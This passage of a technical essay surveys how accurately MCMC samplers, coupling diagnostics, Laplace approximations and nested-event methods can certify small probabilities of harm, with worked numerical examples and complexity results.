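| Metropolis-adjusted Langevin | κ · √d · ln²(1/ε) | 36 |
| Reflected proximal dynamics | √κ · d^(1/4), times logarithms | about 12 |
| Kook and Vempala's sampler | d²Λ · ln⁶(1/ε) | 46,656 |

The Metropolis-adjusted algorithm adds an accept-or-reject step to the Langevin algorithm. The underdamped algorithm can produce a warm start for it in about κ · √d steps, because a warm start doesn't have to be accurate.

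Yuan, Guo and Chen (2026) speed up the proximal sampler in *Reflected Proximal Dynamics for Accelerated High-Accuracy Log-Concave Sampling*. In every round, the original sampler adds fresh noise to the current point x to get y. This makes the chain wander, so n moves of length s take it only about s√n. They instead replace y with its mirror image, 2x − y. Successive moves can then point in similar directions, so n of them can cover a distance close to sn. Occasional fresh draws stop the chain from getting stuck in a cycle. Including the search for a warm start, the computation needed grows like κ^(6/7) · d^(1/4), times logarithms. The factor of 12 in the table comes from their formula for a warm start, with d = 100, κ = 10 and the unspecified constants set to 1.

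Their proof also shows where the additive error comes from. The practical algorithm limits how much work its subroutines can do. Its output matches that of an idealised chain unless a run reaches one of these limits or an approximate draw differs from the exact one. The probability of a mismatch is small, but nothing restricts where the output lands when one occurs.

A poor dependence on ε can come from the proof rather than the algorithm. The hit-and-run walk, for example, picks a random line through the current point and moves to a random point on it. According to Kook and Vempala, the first analysis gave a running time proportional to 1/ε², and a later one by Lovász and Vempala reduced this dependence to ln(1/ε). For the same algorithm, the estimated increase in running time when ε shrinks from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹² fell from a factor of 10²⁰ to a factor of about six.

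With large datasets, reaching a small error can again take a lot of computation. Calculating the exact gradient of a log-posterior means going through every observation, so many practitioners estimate it from a random subset. In *High-accuracy log-concave sampling with stochastic queries*, Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2026) show that the computation needed can still grow like a power of ln(1/ε) if the errors in these estimates have light tails. If we know only that their variance is bounded, even the best algorithm needs computation that grows like 1/ε.

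### Unknown constants and separated peaks

Growth rates alone aren't enough to determine how long to run a sampler. The step size and running time in Yuan and colleagues' theorem depend on two constants that they prove exist but don't give values for. Lovász and Vempala give an explicit bound for hit-and-run of 10³⁰ steps, multiplied by d², several logarithms and a measure of how elongated the target is. At a billion steps per second, 10³⁰ steps would take about 30 trillion years. The walk almost certainly converges much faster than that, but a certificate requires a proved bound.

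The theorems for strongly log-concave targets also require limits on the curvature of f. These are easy to find for some posteriors. In logistic regression with a normal prior, for example, the prior guarantees a minimum curvature, and we can calculate a maximum from the data. But many posteriors aren't log-concave.

Separated peaks are a bigger problem. Suppose the Langevin diffusion starts from a standard normal distribution and the target is again the two-peak one, with 1% of its mass around 10. The total-variation error is just under 0.01 at the start, and it then falls only as mass moves into the small peak, by a factor of e about every 25,000 units of time. An error of 10⁻⁷ takes about 290,000 units, and 10⁻¹² takes about 580,000. Once the diffusion is crossing between the peaks, the time grows only with the logarithm of 1/error, as promised. But going from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷ takes far longer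 than the logarithms suggest, and if the peaks were 20 apart it would take about 2 × 10²¹ units.

A better algorithm can't always avoid this. *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Zhou and Suzuki, 2026) studies targets that satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, and defines κ as the largest curvature of f divided by α, the constant in its form of the inequality. (In the earlier notation, α is 1/K, so a larger α means faster convergence.) The paper constructs targets with a constant fraction of the mass hidden in small caps. In enough dimensions (at least about ln² κ), any sampler needs a number of evaluations proportional to κ to reach a total-variation error of 0.1, even if it is given the location of the highest density and starts from a distribution whose density is at most four times the target's. For such targets, most of the evaluations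 are already needed for errors much larger than 10⁻⁷.

### Error bounds from simulations

If theory doesn't supply the constants, we can try to estimate the error by running the chain. Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, run two copies, one L steps ahead of the other. They choose the random numbers so that the copies eventually meet, and from then on the copies stay together. If the leading copy has taken τ steps when they meet, then

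TV(μ_t, π) ≤ E[max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉)],

where μ_t is the chain's distribution after t steps and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The proof adds up the distances from μ_t to μ_(t+L), from μ_(t+L) to μ_(t+2L), and so on until the chain reaches the target. Each distance is at most the probability that the copies haven't met by then.

We have to estimate this average from repeated runs, which limits how small an error we can certify. Each run contributes a whole number, so the average over 500 runs is either 0 or at least 0.002. Even an average of 0 doesn't prove that the error is tiny. If the copies meet late with probability x, the chance that none of n independent runs has a late meeting is (1 − x)ⁿ, or about e^(−nx). This is below 5% only if x is above about 3/n, so 500 runs without a late meeting show, at 95% confidence, only that x is below 0.006. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁷ would take about 30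 million runs. We would also need a limit on how late the copies can meet, because a few extremely late meetings can dominate the average.

The errors researchers estimate this way are much larger. Biswas and colleagues use a threshold of 0.25 to compare the mixing times of two Langevin algorithms. *A simple Markov chain for independent Bernoulli variables conditioned on their sum* (2020) uses 0.01, estimated from 500 runs with a lag of 1.

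Biswas and colleagues also show that the method can underestimate the error. Their target has two equal peaks, at −4 and 4, and the chains start near 10. With a lag of 1, the copies met quickly in the nearer peak in all of the first 1,000 runs, so the estimated error fell quickly although the chains had missed half the target. With 5,000 runs, a copy occasionally crossed to the other peak before the copies met, and the estimate became much larger. A lag of 18,000 gave consistent results even with 1,000 runs, because the leading copy had time to visit both peaks. But if a peak has a mass of only 10⁻⁶, even a fully converged copy is there only one time in a million, so noticing the peak would take about a million runs.

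*General coupling-based f-divergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Corenflos and Dau, 2025) estimates target-first divergences, including chi-squared, which is much more useful for rare harms than total variation. The method starts many chains from a known distribution and gives each a weight equal to the target's unnormalised density divided by the starting density, both evaluated at the chain's first point. Whenever two paired chains meet, the method replaces both weights with their average. The spread of the weights then gives an upper bound on the divergence, but only in the limit of infinitely many chains.

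With a finite number of chains, the estimate can miss a peak for the same reason the k̂ diagnostic can. In the two-peak example, a million chains started from a standard normal distribution would give an estimate close to 0, although the chi-squared divergence at the start is about 3 × 10³⁹. Corenflos and Dau could compare their method with that of Biswas and colleagues for total variation, and they found their own bounds looser.

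### Computable bounds for the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces a posterior with a bell curve with the same peak and the same curvature there. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, derive error bounds that users can calculate from their data, even if the posterior isn't log-concave. These bounds are closer to what a harm certificate needs because they contain no unknown constants.

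The main term of the total-variation bound is proportional to d/√n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. In general, no bound can have a better rate. If the constant of proportionality were 1, a model with five parameters would need 250,000 observations for an error of 0.01 and 2.5 × 10¹³ for an error of 10⁻⁶. More computation wouldn't reduce the error, which arises because the posterior isn't exactly a bell curve.

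Kasprzak and colleagues are mostly interested in means and variances, for which the bounds become useful with far fewer observations. In a logistic regression with five parameters and a heavy-tailed prior, their Wasserstein bound falls below the size of the posterior mean at about 1,300 observations, and their bound on the covariance error falls below the size of the covariance at about 3,000. They also explain how to use the total-variation bound to find a region that holds at least a given share of the posterior, such as 95%. This works only if the bound is below 5%, just as a harm certificate works only if the bound is below the acceptable probability.

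Calculating the bounds is slow in higher dimensions. On a laptop, calculating them for 50 sample sizes took about 35 minutes with five parameters and more than eight hours with nine. Much of this time goes into finding the largest third derivative of the log-posterior near its peak. Kasprzak and colleagues used a numerical optimiser, which they warn may return a value below the true maximum. The bound would then be too low, so a strict certificate would need a slower search that is guaranteed not to underestimate the maximum.

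### Splitting a rare event into common ones

We can also avoid estimating a small probability directly. Suppose A is the last of six nested events, A₁ ⊃ A₂ ⊃ … ⊃ A₆ = A. Then

π(A) = π(A₁) · π(A₂ | A₁) · … · π(A₆ | A₅).

For a standard normal target, with harm defined as a value above 4.75, we can take A₁ to A₆ to be the events that the value exceeds 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Each factor is then about 0.1, and their product is about one in a million. If we sample from each conditional distribution with a total-variation error of at most 0.001, each factor has a relative error of at most about 1%. The relative error of the product is then at most about 1.01⁶ − 1, or 6%, not counting the random error from finitely many draws. Estimating the probability directly with the same precision would require a total-variation error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

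This method also needs far fewer draws than direct sampling. With 10,000 independent draws at each level, or 60,000 in all, the standard error of the product is about 7%. Direct sampling would need about 185 million draws to match that. Engineers call the method subset simulation and use it to estimate the failure probabilities of structures.

The same idea connects sampling with counting. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *Random Generation of Combinatorial Structures from a Uniform Distribution*, showed that for a large class of problems, an efficient algorithm for sampling solutions almost uniformly gives an efficient algorithm for counting them to within a small relative error, and vice versa. Suppose a puzzle has 300 yes-or-no variables and N solutions, and we want to estimate N. We sample solutions and estimate how often the first variable takes its more common value. We then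 fix the variable at that value and repeat with the next variable, sampling only from the remaining solutions. Once we have fixed every variable, only one solution is left, so the product of the 300 estimated fractions is an estimate of 1/N.

Each fraction is at least ½, so an additive error of 0.00005 in each gives a relative error of about 3% in N. If the puzzle has ten solutions, a random string solves it with probability 5 × 10⁻⁹⁰, and we can estimate even this probability to within 3%.

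Volume computation works in a similar way. A ball of diameter 1 fills only about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of a 100-dimensional cube of side 1, so random points in the cube would practically never hit it. But about 330 intermediate shapes can connect the ball to the cube, each the overlap of the cube with a slightly larger ball and each at least half the volume of the next. Lovász and Vempala extend the idea to integrals of log-concave functions by starting with a nearly flat function and gradually changing it into the one they want to integrate. If the function isn't too elongated, the number of evaluations grows like d⁴/s² for a relative error of s, ignoring logarithms.

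If the target is log-concave and the harmful set is convex, p is a ratio of two such integrals. We can then estimate p to within a small relative error without the amount of computation growing like 1/p. The theorem allows a small probability of failure that the user can choose.

### Sampling each conditional distribution

The nested method needs a good sampler at every level. We can't take a sampler for π and keep only the draws that land in A₅, because conditioning on an event with probability 10⁻⁵ can magnify the sampler's error 100,000 times. Users therefore usually run a separate Markov chain at each level, starting from the previous level's draws that reached it. If an early level misses part of the harmful region, later levels may never reach it.

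Suppose a separate peak with mass 10⁻⁴ lies entirely inside A, and the rest of the target gives A₁ to A₆ probabilities from 0.1 down to 10⁻⁶. The peak makes up only 0.1% of A₁, so the first conditional sampler could miss it and stay within its allowed error of 0.001. But the peak makes up 1% of A₂, 9% of A₃ and half of A₄. If the later samplers start from draws that missed the peak and never reach it, their accuracy guarantees do not hold, and we would report a harm probability of one in a million when the true probability is about 100 times higher.

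The conditional distributions can also be harder to sample than the target. A standard normal distribution has a single peak, but if harm means a value above 4.75 or below −4.75, each conditional distribution has two separate pieces, and a chain that takes small steps can't cross the gap between them. A complicated system may cause harm in many unrelated ways, and we may not know how many.

### From an accurate sampler to an accurate number

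Even a perfect sampler produces only draws, so we have to estimate probabilities from them. If n exact draws include no harmful outcome, we can be 95% confident only that the probability of harm, p, is below about 3/n. Certifying that p is below one in a billion therefore takes about three billion draws. With an approximate sampler whose error is ε, the bound becomes 3/n + ε, so when ε = 10⁻⁷, certifying one in a million takes about 3.3 million draws instead of three million. A high-accuracy sampler needs only slightly more computation per draw as ε falls, but the number of draws still grows in inverse proportion to the acceptable probability.

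A confidence of 95% may also be too low for a system that checks many actions, since an action just above the acceptable risk would pass about one time in twenty. The number of draws needed grows slowly as the confidence rises. If we accept a probability δ of wrongly certifying such an action, the limit is ln(1/δ)/n. For δ = 10⁻⁹ this is about 21/n, compared with 3/n at 95% confidence, so we need about seven times as many draws to reach the same limit.

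Bayesian networks can be easy to sample from even when their probabilities are hard to approximate. A Bayesian network is a set of variables, each with a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of certain earlier variables. Drawing the variables in order (forward sampling) quickly gives an exact draw from the whole network. Yet approximating an event's probability to within a fixed relative error is NP-hard, as Dagum and Luby (1993) discuss in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard*. A fast method that worked for every network would also solve many problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Roth (1996), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, shows that the problem remains NP-hard even if the approximation may be wrong by an exponentially large factor.

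Suppose 300 variables are fair coin flips, and the remaining variables compute whether the flips satisfy a given logical formula. The probability that they do is the number of satisfying combinations divided by 2³⁰⁰. An estimate with a relative error below 100% is zero if no combination works and positive otherwise, so we could use it to determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

We can still certify a fixed threshold. For a threshold of one in a million, three million forward draws without harm are enough, however large the network is. But a harm check usually has to condition on what the system has observed, and forward sampling has to discard every draw that contradicts the evidence. If the evidence has a probability of 10⁻⁹, we would need about a billion draws to keep one.

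Dagum and Luby proved that approximating a conditional probability is also NP-hard, even to within any additive error below ½. If we could do it quickly, we could also quickly find a combination of flips that satisfies the formula, whenever one exists. We take "the formula is satisfied" as the evidence and estimate the probability that the first flip is heads. If the estimate is at least ½, the true probability is above zero, so we set the flip to heads; otherwise we set it to tails. We then add this choice to the evidence and repeat for the next flip.

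These results are about the hardest networks, and many real ones are easier. If the connections between the variables form a tree and the probability tables are small, a standard algorithm calculates the exact probability of any single variable's value, given the evidence, without sampling.
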